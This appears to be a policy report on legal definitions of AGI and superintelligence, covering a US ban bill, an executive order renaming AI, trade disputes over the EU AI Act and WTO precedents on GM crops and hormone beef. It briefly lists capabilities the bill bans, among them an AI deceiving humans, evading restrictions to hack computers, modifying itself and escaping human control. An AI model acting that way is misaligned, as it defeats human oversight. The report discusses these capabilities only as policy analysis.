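The table below adds two American definitions from September 2026. One is in the sponsors' summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar. The other is in President Trump's order renaming AI.

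| Definition | What decides the stage | Where GPT-5 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Glenn | Range of purposes, then who sets the goals | Between narrow and general |
| *Levels of AGI* | Percentile on most cognitive tasks | Level 1 or 2 out of 5 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Total score across ten domains | 57%, so not AGI |
| Sanders and Casar | Matching people across a broad range of tasks | Arguably superintelligence |
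| Trump's executive order | Being AI at all | "Super Intelligence" |

GPT-5 probably did better than the median skilled adult at many written tasks, which suggests Level 2 on the Google DeepMind grid, but its inability to keep learning from experience suggests Level 1.

Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". GPT-5 scored full marks in two of the ten domains and nine out of ten for general knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that these three domains are a broad range, but a defence lawyer would point to the other seven. The executive order leaves no room for this dispute because it classifies all AI, including GPT-5, as Super Intelligence.

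### Putting a stage into law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released their bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

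The sponsors' summary gives two ways for a system to qualify as superintelligent. The first is to have a high enough level of general ability, or to be a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. A developer would therefore have to consider what its model could do after further training as well as what it does now. The second is to be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

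The words "match or exceed" set a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system that only matches people is normally called AGI. Press reports of the bill describe a higher bar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains" or could destroy humanity, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses "exceeds". The wording determines whether the ban starts at AGI or above it.

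The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, including inside a company, if it had any of six "precursor" characteristics, which the bill defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

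Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw the leading models already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors themselves said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

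Reason seems to be right about the wording. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a government could stop development at the last moment. If a superintelligent system might escape human control, a ban that applied only after someone had built one would come too late, so the law would have to prohibit an earlier step. The sponsors already intend to pause advanced development for a while, but that pause would end once the new department has its rules, and the ban on precursors has no such end point. A company would presumably have to remove the characteristic from a model to keep it, and according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

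A more practical weakness is that the characteristics, as these accounts describe them, set no measurable threshold. A developer can calculate whether its model has passed 10^25 operations, but not whether a capability "could lead to" superintelligence. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The original bill uses that term once, without defining it, so a narrower bill would need a definition that American law does not yet contain.

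Anthropic has already had trouble with wording of this kind. In the Tech Policy Press essay *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) recounts how the company promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met this description "under a very literal reading", but it did not think the model posed the level of risk it had had in mind. It rewrote the threshold in May. A company can rewrite its own policy, but only Congress could amend a criminal statute, and prosecutors could rely on the literal reading until it did.

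If the bill became law, possessing a model could be a crime in the United States while the same model was on sale in Europe, subject to the duties for systemic risk. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was more cautious. It proposed a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI.

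### How the United States renamed AI

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar released their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he also rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". Other governments therefore first heard the new name alongside a refusal to negotiate over the technology.

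The name was not new. In *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, Croxton (2026) described the plan as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), says that American technology now far exceeds what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. It also says that today's frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, because they amplify human ingenuity and make previously impossible work possible in science, medicine and nearly every other field.

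These reasons concern the most advanced systems, but the order's definition covers all AI. The order defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters.

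Many Americans have kept the old term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of the federal name. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models near or at "the high bar of super intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly adopted the new term, though not consistently. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in a Department of Energy announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their descriptions. NIST, the standards agency, edited its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the federal order, but the description of the page's illustration still refers to "areas of AI".

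Some supporters of the name use it differently from the order. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November. *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (Hammond, 2026) keeps "artificial intelligence" as the umbrella term for everything from spam filters to language models. It uses "Super Intelligence" to mean persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, which is a less advanced stage than most researchers have in mind.

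### The name goes abroad

The administration had its first success abroad within a week, when 16 other countries endorsed a declaration on research policy, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, at a science forum in Kyoto. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) cites the White House as saying that the declaration recognises an opportunity to use "super intelligence, or SI" to speed up discovery. The 16 were Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

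This is weak evidence that those governments accept the name. The text they endorsed covers research grants, access to computing and the training of young scientists, and few ministers would reject that over one word. Six of the governments belong to the EU and still apply its "AI Act", and South Korea still has its "AI Basic Act".

The International Monetary Fund was harder to persuade. In mid-October the US Treasury was negotiating with other members to put "super intelligence" into the statement of the fund's steering committee. Erin Browne, the Treasury's head of international affairs, called the term a clear American priority and a more precise description of the technology. Browne would not tell Reuters whether the United States would refuse to sign a statement without it, according to *USA vil have internationale partnere til at bruge ordet superintelligens* (2026) in the Danish newspaper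 B.T.

*美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that also drew on Reuters, described two options if the members could not agree. The committee's chair, the Saudi finance minister, could publish a summary in the chair's name, or the text could replace both terms with a neutral one such as "new technologies".

The outcome on 17 October combined the two. The committee issued a chair's statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and did not mention artificial intelligence. The phrase looks like a compromise over the name. The use of a chair's statement reveals much less about the dispute, because the committee has regularly issued them since 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made joint texts difficult.

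The administration also hopes the name will catch on through the G20, which the United States chairs this year and whose leaders meet in Miami in December.

### Does the name matter?

Bello argues that it does, because superintelligence already referred to a threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, uses it for AI that is "smarter than humans across the board", which current systems are not. Once the word covers all AI, governments cannot use it to single out the most capable systems for stricter checks. The new usage also implies that developers have already reached the top of the scale. Bello thinks the timing is bad because the leaders of 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call for an institution that could bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

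The administration could reply that "artificial intelligence" was never a precise term either, and that a name should reflect what the technology can now do. Hammond notes that frontier models make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars. That is a good argument for giving such models a new name, but not for giving spam filters the same one. Trump ran into the difficulty Bello describes when he defended the term on 4 December. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." Officials would now need another word to specify which systems those are.

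Governments can work around the dispute over the word "superintelligence", which limits the damage. The American order of June 2026 calls its class "covered frontier models", and the EU's class is for models with "systemic risk", so neither depends on the word. The Sanders and Casar bill does use it, but supplies its own definition, which a court would apply whatever the president called AI. A treaty could also define the word, but its drafters would have to spend time explaining that a limit on superintelligence was not a limit on all AI, and the American delegation would be under orders to use the word in the wider sense.

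So far the name has not changed anyone's legal duties. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) confirms that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026) describes a terminology problem for companies' compliance programmes, but no change for now in legal definitions. A developer's obligations in Brussels, Seoul and Sacramento were the same on 30 September as two days earlier. The harm has been diplomatic and fairly small. Officials at a meeting about the world economy spent time arguing over a word, and the resulting phrase is vaguer than either of the disputed terms.

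That could change if Congress acts. The order also tells the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the current definition of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports a 60-day deadline, which expired on 28 November, but no draft appears to be public yet. A new definition would have little legal effect if it only changed the name, but if it covered more or fewer systems, it could change the scope of every federal law that relies on the present definition. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for NIST's work on AI standards.

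## How a difference in classification becomes a trade dispute

When a government puts foreign companies' AI products in a strict class, their home government may treat the classification as a trade barrier. The United States has objected to the EU's AI Act on these grounds. However, most American threats have been over European rules for online platforms and taxes on digital services, and the United States does not yet appear to have imposed a new tariff because of how another country classifies AI.

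### From a class to a dispute

A dispute of this kind develops in about five steps, and it can stop at any of them:

1. A state puts certain AI systems in a class that carries duties.
2. The duties apply to foreign companies as well as domestic ones.
3. The foreign companies persuade their government that the rule discriminates against them.
4. That government complains, threatens or retaliates.
5. The first state keeps its rule, delays it or changes it.

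The EU's classes apply to foreign companies by design. The National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that the Act can cover a company with no physical presence in Europe if people there use the output of its high-risk system. Nagrath's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026) points out that American firms are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU. It argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up.

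Companies then need their government to take up the complaint. In the United States, they can raise it each year when the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) asks for public comments before its report on foreign trade barriers, due by 31 March. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) said in a submission that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or will probably cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. For the 2026 report, CCIA, an American technology lobby, listed 516 existing and proposed digital barriers in 61 countries.

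Whether the US government treats the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier depends partly on its politics. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) once listed the Act as a barrier, but in 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech industry group, complained that USTR had dropped or scaled back that entry and several others. The Trump administration listed the Act in both 2025 and 2026.

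The two sides also mean different things by discrimination. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) argues that a country may respond when an ally's rules "disproportionately burden the other's leading firms". Its main example is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. On this view, a rule with neutral wording can discriminate if the most successful companies happen to be foreign. The European Commission replies that its rules are the same for every company operating in the EU.

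### Is an AI system a good or a service?

Which of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules on discrimination apply to an AI product depends on whether it is a good or a service. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which limits the use of product rules to obstruct trade, covers only goods. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A hospital scanner with AI inside it is a good, while a chatbot used through a browser looks like a service. Downloaded model weights could be either, and a developer may sell the same model in all three forms.

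고 (2026), a Korean trade official, argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that AI combines features of goods and services and keeps changing, whereas the drafters of the TBT Agreement had static, tangible products in mind. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, also treats whether AI fits the agreement as an open question.

The answer matters because the GATS is weaker. It requires a government to treat foreign service companies no worse than domestic ones, but only in the sectors that government has promised to open. An American complaint about the systemic-risk class might therefore begin with an argument over whether a language model falls within Europe's commitments on computer services, most of which date from the 1990s.

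Even for goods, the TBT Agreement's main tests apply only to a "technical regulation". WTO judges have held that such a rule must apply to an identifiable product, set out the product's characteristics and be mandatory. Marta Soprana, a trade-law scholar, argued in 2024 that the AI Act meets all three conditions. The second is the doubtful one, because the Act can classify a system as high-risk based on its use rather than its code.

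Past rulings support different conclusions. In a case about seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a rule about how a product is made needs a sufficient link to the product's characteristics. In Malaysia's later case about palm oil, a panel treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel. If that is right, being high-risk could perhaps be a characteristic of software. The duties for systemic-risk models are harder to treat as rules about a product's characteristics, since many of them, such as reporting incidents and preventing theft, concern the developer's conduct.

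### Four tests for a technical regulation

If the TBT Agreement does apply, a country must treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. A country does not break this rule merely because most of the companies in a regulated class are foreign. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, because the same law allowed menthol cigarettes, most of which were American. To win a similar case against the EU, the United States would need to find a European model, much like the American ones, that fell outside the systemic-risk class for no good regulatory reason. This would be difficult, because the threshold of 10^25 operations applies equally to French and Californian developers.

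The agreement also requires that a rule restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety, national security or preventing deception. A complainant usually proposes a less restrictive alternative, and could find several in other countries' AI laws. The United States could argue that South Korea and California manage with lighter duties and a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The EU could answer that those laws give less protection, and that WTO members may choose how much protection they want.

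Another test is whether a rule uses international standards. Members must use a relevant standard if one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. If a rule follows such a standard and has one of the aims named in the agreement, judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. By August 2025 the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 37 standards and was preparing 47 more. One of the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI. It doesn't specify which models are dangerous, so it would be little help to a panel judging a compute threshold.

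WTO members must give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's rules as equivalent to their own if those rules achieve the same aims. The EU could consider American rules and still refuse to accept them. It would have little to accept for frontier models, since the United States has no federal statute on them and its assessments are secret.

A final ruling in such a dispute is unlikely. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

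### China's complaint about the AI Act

Governments use the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade to notify each other of draft rules and question each other's drafts. The EU notified its draft AI Act on 11 November 2021. The notification did not settle whether AI is a good, and therefore covered by the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because a member loses nothing by notifying a rule that the agreement may not cover.

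China took the matter further. In March 2022 it raised a "specific trade concern", a formal way of questioning another member's rule without starting a legal case. China called the Act's definition of AI systems too broad and asked the EU to remove regulators' power to see source code. The EU replied that its definition was neutral between technologies and drew on the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It added that regulators would need to give reasons before seeing any code. From November 2022 China also questioned the procedures for checking compliance and the size of the penalties.

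The final Act kept the power to see source code. China's objection to the definition was largely a dispute about classification, because the definition determines which software the Act covers. But it had little to do with the present argument over powerful models, since the draft that China criticised had no class for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added that class later.

Such exchanges are fairly common and usually mild. By June 2025, WTO members had notified roughly 500 rules on digital products and had raised about 50 specific trade concerns in response. Governments often settle these concerns privately, so it can be hard to tell whether a complaint changed anything.

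### American pressure on the EU

The United States has mostly bypassed the WTO. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. USTR itself decides whether a practice is "unreasonable" and burdens American commerce, and a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement. The EU therefore can't end a Section 301 case by showing that its rule would pass the WTO's tests.

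| Date | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter to the Commission and several governments | Draft code for general-purpose AI |
| December 2025 | Refusal to lower steel and aluminium tariffs | EU technology rules in general |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees and restrictions on European service companies | Taxes, fines, lawsuits and directives |
| March 2026 | Annual report on trade barriers | Many data, platform and tax laws, and the AI Act |
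| June 2026 | Threat of 100% tariffs | Digital services taxes |
| July 2026 | Announcement of a Section 301 investigation | Fines on technology companies |
| November 2026 | Proposed 15% tariff on EU goods | Excess manufacturing capacity |

Only the letter of April 2025 was specifically about AI. Nairametrics' *Trump pushes back against Europe’s new AI rules as trade tensions rise*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes how the US Mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had called the draft "unworkable", and Alphabet had criticised its provisions on copyright and external testing. These companies objected to the duties that came with the class, not to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission published the final code that July, and Meta refused to sign it.

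By December the dispute had widened to include tariffs on European steel and aluminium. American officials had made clear that they would not lower these tariffs unless the EU eased some of its technology rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, replied on 15 December that the rules were "democratically adopted" and that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty". A German steelmaker could therefore lose sales in America because of the EU's technology rules.

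USTR then openly threatened European service companies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that USTR accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing" taxes, fines, lawsuits and directives, and pointed out that American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. The companies it listed included Spotify and Accenture, according to *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump*. The threat came after the EU fined the social network X $140 million under its law on online content. The Commission repeated that its rules applied "equally and fairly to all companies".

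The AI Act was at most a small part of this. CEPA observes that people in Washington often bundle European technology laws together, so a complaint about "EU rules" may include the AI Act even if it is mainly about other laws. The threat also extended to any other country that followed "an EU-style strategy", and CEPA expected some governments to hesitate. If so, the pressure could discourage a country from creating a strict AI class, and no trade dispute would appear on the record.

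USTR's (2026) trade-barriers report, released on 31 March, has a similar balance. St. Louis (2026) counted the report's entries in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen. Besides the AI Act, USTR criticises AI policies in five other jurisdictions, but largely because they favour local industry, as Japan's subsidies for domestic AI do. It lists 34 jurisdictions for their rules on moving data across borders and nine for digital competition laws. CCIA, which supports the report as strongly as Public Citizen opposes it, mentions taxes, platform rules and data laws in its summary but no AI law.

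In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency law. Trump announced a 10% levy on imports from around the world instead, which the Commission said would push duties on some European exports above the level in the EU-US trade deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Warns That Trump’s New Tariff Policy Breaks Trade Deal* (2026). The ruling probably made Section 301 more important, though Section 301 tariffs take longer because USTR has to investigate first.

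The EU carried on with the deal. When its negotiators agreed in May to remove duties on American goods, USTR welcomed the step but said Brussels still had to deal with non-tariff barriers and regulation, as Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reports. The EU gave its final approval in June. That month, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

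On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation into what he called unfair fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The immediate cause was an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026). Members of Congress had asked for an investigation that week, and they too had named the EU's platform laws (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

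The most concrete tariff threat in late 2026 came from a different investigation. In November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that burdened American commerce. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The Commission has meanwhile kept enforcing the AI Act against American developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

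### What delayed the EU's high-risk rules?

The EU delayed part of the AI Act during this campaign, but the delay seems to have owed more to Europe's own companies than to American pressure. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, which many European banks, employers and manufacturers would have had to meet. Washington would probably have chosen instead to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers, but the EU left those on schedule.

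European companies had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. In November 2025, before USTR's threat in December, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, the same day Trump announced his investigation.

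Given these dates, the later threats could not have caused the proposal, but the American letter of April 2025 could have. The late technical standards were also a practical reason for delay.

CEPA reports that people in Brussels broadly accepted that regulation was not helping innovation. Commission and national officials privately thought that open American attacks were more likely to hinder than help the effort to cut rules, because European leaders could not be seen to give in. Officials have an interest in denying that they gave way, but the continued fines on American companies support their account.

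European industry and late standards are enough to explain the delay. American pressure may still have helped the politicians who already wanted lighter rules, or made the Commission more cautious in ways that don't appear in the public record. It is hard to estimate how much this mattered.

### Why South Korea has faced fewer complaints

The United States has objected much less to South Korea's AI Basic Act, although its two classes resemble the EU's. In 2025 the International Trade Administration, the US Commerce Department's trade-promotion agency, described the law in *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* as both an opportunity and "a potential regulatory challenge" for American companies. After the law took effect, the agency's *South Korea AI Basic Act* called it "flexible" and contrasted it with "the more prescriptive EU model".

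This seems likely to be because breaking the Korean law costs companies little, given the small maximum fine and the grace period. Equal treatment of foreign and domestic companies is not the reason, since the law requires larger foreign companies to have a local agent. The American guidance presents that requirement as one more thing for companies to prepare.

American complaints about AI in Korea have been about market access. The 2026 trade-barriers report has a new section on AI procurement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The complaint there is that in May 2025 the science ministry let only Korean companies bid to supply advanced chips and cloud services. The article includes no objection to the AI Basic Act's classes.

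One complaint concerns how Korea classifies data. A new security framework sorts public-sector data into three levels of sensitivity, and American cloud companies fear they will have to keep most of it on physically separate networks. Such a rule could keep an American AI model out of Korean government offices even if Korea's AI Basic Act did not put the model in a special class.

In March 2026 USTR announced that Korea had also made a general pledge not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services laws, according to The Asia Business Daily's *USTR: Korea Pledges Not to Discriminate Against U.S. Companies* (2026). The next month US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU, The Korea Times (2026) reports. His office was conducting Section 301 investigations at the time.

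Korea's leniency also has domestic causes. In a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, attributes the grace period to requests from businesses and to the EU's delays. Lee recommends that Korea now phase in enforcement and raise its fines. That would make the Korean law more like the European one, and it might lose the favourable comparison in the American guidance.

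## Genetically modified crops and hormone-treated beef at the WTO

The United States and the EU have had two long disputes about how to classify a new technology, one over genetically modified crops and the other over beef from cattle given growth hormones. Both are much better documented than any dispute about AI. The United States won the main ruling in each case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the EU kept both of its classifications.

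### Product or process?

American food regulators judge a new food mainly by its characteristics, an approach called product-based classification. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would assess foods from new plant varieties this way, and not by how breeders had made them. The usual test is "substantial equivalence", in which scientists compare the new plant's nutrients, natural toxins and allergens with those of an ordinary variety. If the two match except for the intended change, such as a protein that lets a soybean survive weedkiller, only that change needs a closer look.

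The EU's classification is process-based, meaning it depends on how a plant was made. A 2001 directive covers any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. A developer needs authorisation to sell such a plant, however closely it resembles an ordinary one. EU scientists then assess the plant, and the result depends largely on its characteristics rather than on how it was made.

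The contrast is not perfect, because the US Department of Agriculture also considered process. For many years it reviewed engineered plants if the developer had used genetic material from a plant pest.

### The moratorium on new crops

The United States and Canada complained to the WTO on 13 May 2003 that the EU had approved no new biotech crops since October 1998, and Argentina followed a day later, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The three countries objected to the general halt in approvals, delays for particular products, and bans that France, Germany, Italy, Greece and others had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. They did not challenge the EU's approval law itself. The EU denied that there was a moratorium.

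The panel decided the case under the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. The agreement requires governments to base these rules on a scientific risk assessment and to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

The panel published its report in September 2006, more than three years after the complaints. It found that the EU had applied a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and that this had caused undue delays. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the case.

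Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, explain that the panel gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. One engineered potato had waited more than seven years for a decision, yet the complainants failed to prove that the delay was undue. The panel considered two possible justifications for the general halt in approvals. The first was that the EU's old law was inadequate and was being replaced by a better one, but the panel found that the EU could have approved crops in the meantime with extra conditions. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that regulators could be cautious, but not that they could put off decisions indefinitely.

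The national bans failed because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed these crops and found them safe enough to approve, and the countries with bans had no adequate risk assessments of their own. To defend the bans, the EU's lawyers had to cast doubt on the committees' work.

The panel avoided the questions that most people cared about. According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, the panel did not examine whether the crops were safe, whether they were "like" their conventional counterparts, whether the EU could require approval before sale, or whether assessing each product separately was consistent with WTO law.

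If engineered maize was "like" ordinary maize, treating it more strictly could be discrimination. The contents pages of the panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), show that Canada and Argentina argued this point in their first submissions, while the United States relied mainly on the SPS Agreement. The panel did not decide whether engineered and ordinary crops were alike. It rejected Argentina's claim because Argentina had not shown that the EU treated engineered crops worse for being foreign.

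The EU said it would comply but needed time. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, the EU objected, and the two sides then agreed to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the case as pending.

### A treaty without the main exporters

The EU also relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in "living modified organisms". The protocol defines one as a living organism that "possesses a novel combination of genetic material obtained through the use of modern biotechnology". The definition therefore depends on both the product (a novel combination) and the process (modern biotechnology). It covers engineered soybeans, which can grow, but not the oil pressed from them.

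Before first shipping such seeds for planting, an exporter must notify the importing country and wait for its consent. The importing country normally has 270 days to decide, and may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Grain for food, feed or processing has a lighter procedure, in which governments share their decisions through an online clearing house.

More than 170 parties have joined the protocol, but several of the largest exporters of engineered crops have not. The United States is not a party to the protocol or to its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Canada and Argentina signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Australia did not sign. The EU cited the protocol against the three complainants, the United States, Canada and Argentina, though none of them was a party to it. The panel ruled that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the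 protocol did not bind every WTO member.

Legal scholars have criticised that reasoning because almost no treaty has exactly the same members as the WTO. But if a later panel followed the reasoning, a country could not rely on an AI treaty to defend its rules against an American complaint unless every WTO member, including the United States, had joined the treaty.

### Counting changes to a plant

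The EU's process-based class became harder to apply once breeders could edit genes. Breeders had used radiation and chemicals for decades to cause random mutations, and the 2001 directive exempted plants made this way. Gene editing can produce the same kind of mutation at a chosen place. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive. Two plants with identical DNA could therefore be classified differently, one as an ordinary crop and the other as a genetically modified organism.

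The EU's network of testing laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can show whether products with identical DNA sequences arose naturally, through conventional breeding or through gene editing. Enforcement therefore depended on records and on the developer's honesty.

The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced, and it sets numerical limits:

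- Each replacement or insertion can involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Deletions can be any length.
- Longer sequences are allowed if they already exist in plants that breeders could cross with the crop, usually on condition that they do not interrupt one of its genes.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein can have at most three of the small edits.
- The whole plant can have at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes.

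The last limit is 20 changes per set of chromosomes, so it depends on the crop. Maize has two sets, so a maize plant can have up to 40 changes. Bread wheat has six, so it can have up to 120. A maize plant with 41 changes is in category 2 and still needs a risk assessment, authorisation and a label as a genetically modified organism.

The limits are meant to identify plants that could have arisen without editing. A forty-first change puts maize over the limit, but nobody claims that it makes the plant dangerous. Officials verify a plant's category by checking it against the criteria, without assessing its risks. A category 1 plant is exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms, but its seeds must be labelled and organic farmers cannot use it.

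Lawmakers made exceptions for two traits. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide goes into category 2 however few changes it has. The regulation's reason for the herbicide exception is that such crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". But these rules don't cover a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance, so regulation still depends partly on how the plant was made.

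For category 1 plants, the regulation is, as EUbusiness describes it, a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic makeup. Crops with genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old law, and these include most of the crops the United States complained about in 2003. The change should still reduce friction over newer crops, since the rules apply equally to imports. According to OFI Magazine, the US Department of Agriculture expects the rules to bring the EU into line with other major farm markets.

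The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then the old rules still cover all edited plants, so breeders will have waited ten years after the court's ruling for a different classification. The Commission can update the numerical criteria as the science advances, much as it can change the compute threshold in the AI Act.

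### Hormone-treated beef

The beef dispute is older and had more direct effects on trade. The EU began restricting growth hormones in 1981, after reports that French farmers were using one illegally in veal and that Italian adolescents had hormonal irregularities. From January 1989 it fully applied a ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones that American farmers could legally use. About 90% of cattle on American feedlots receive such hormones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The United States immediately put 100% tariffs on European goods worth about $93 million a year and kept them until 1996.

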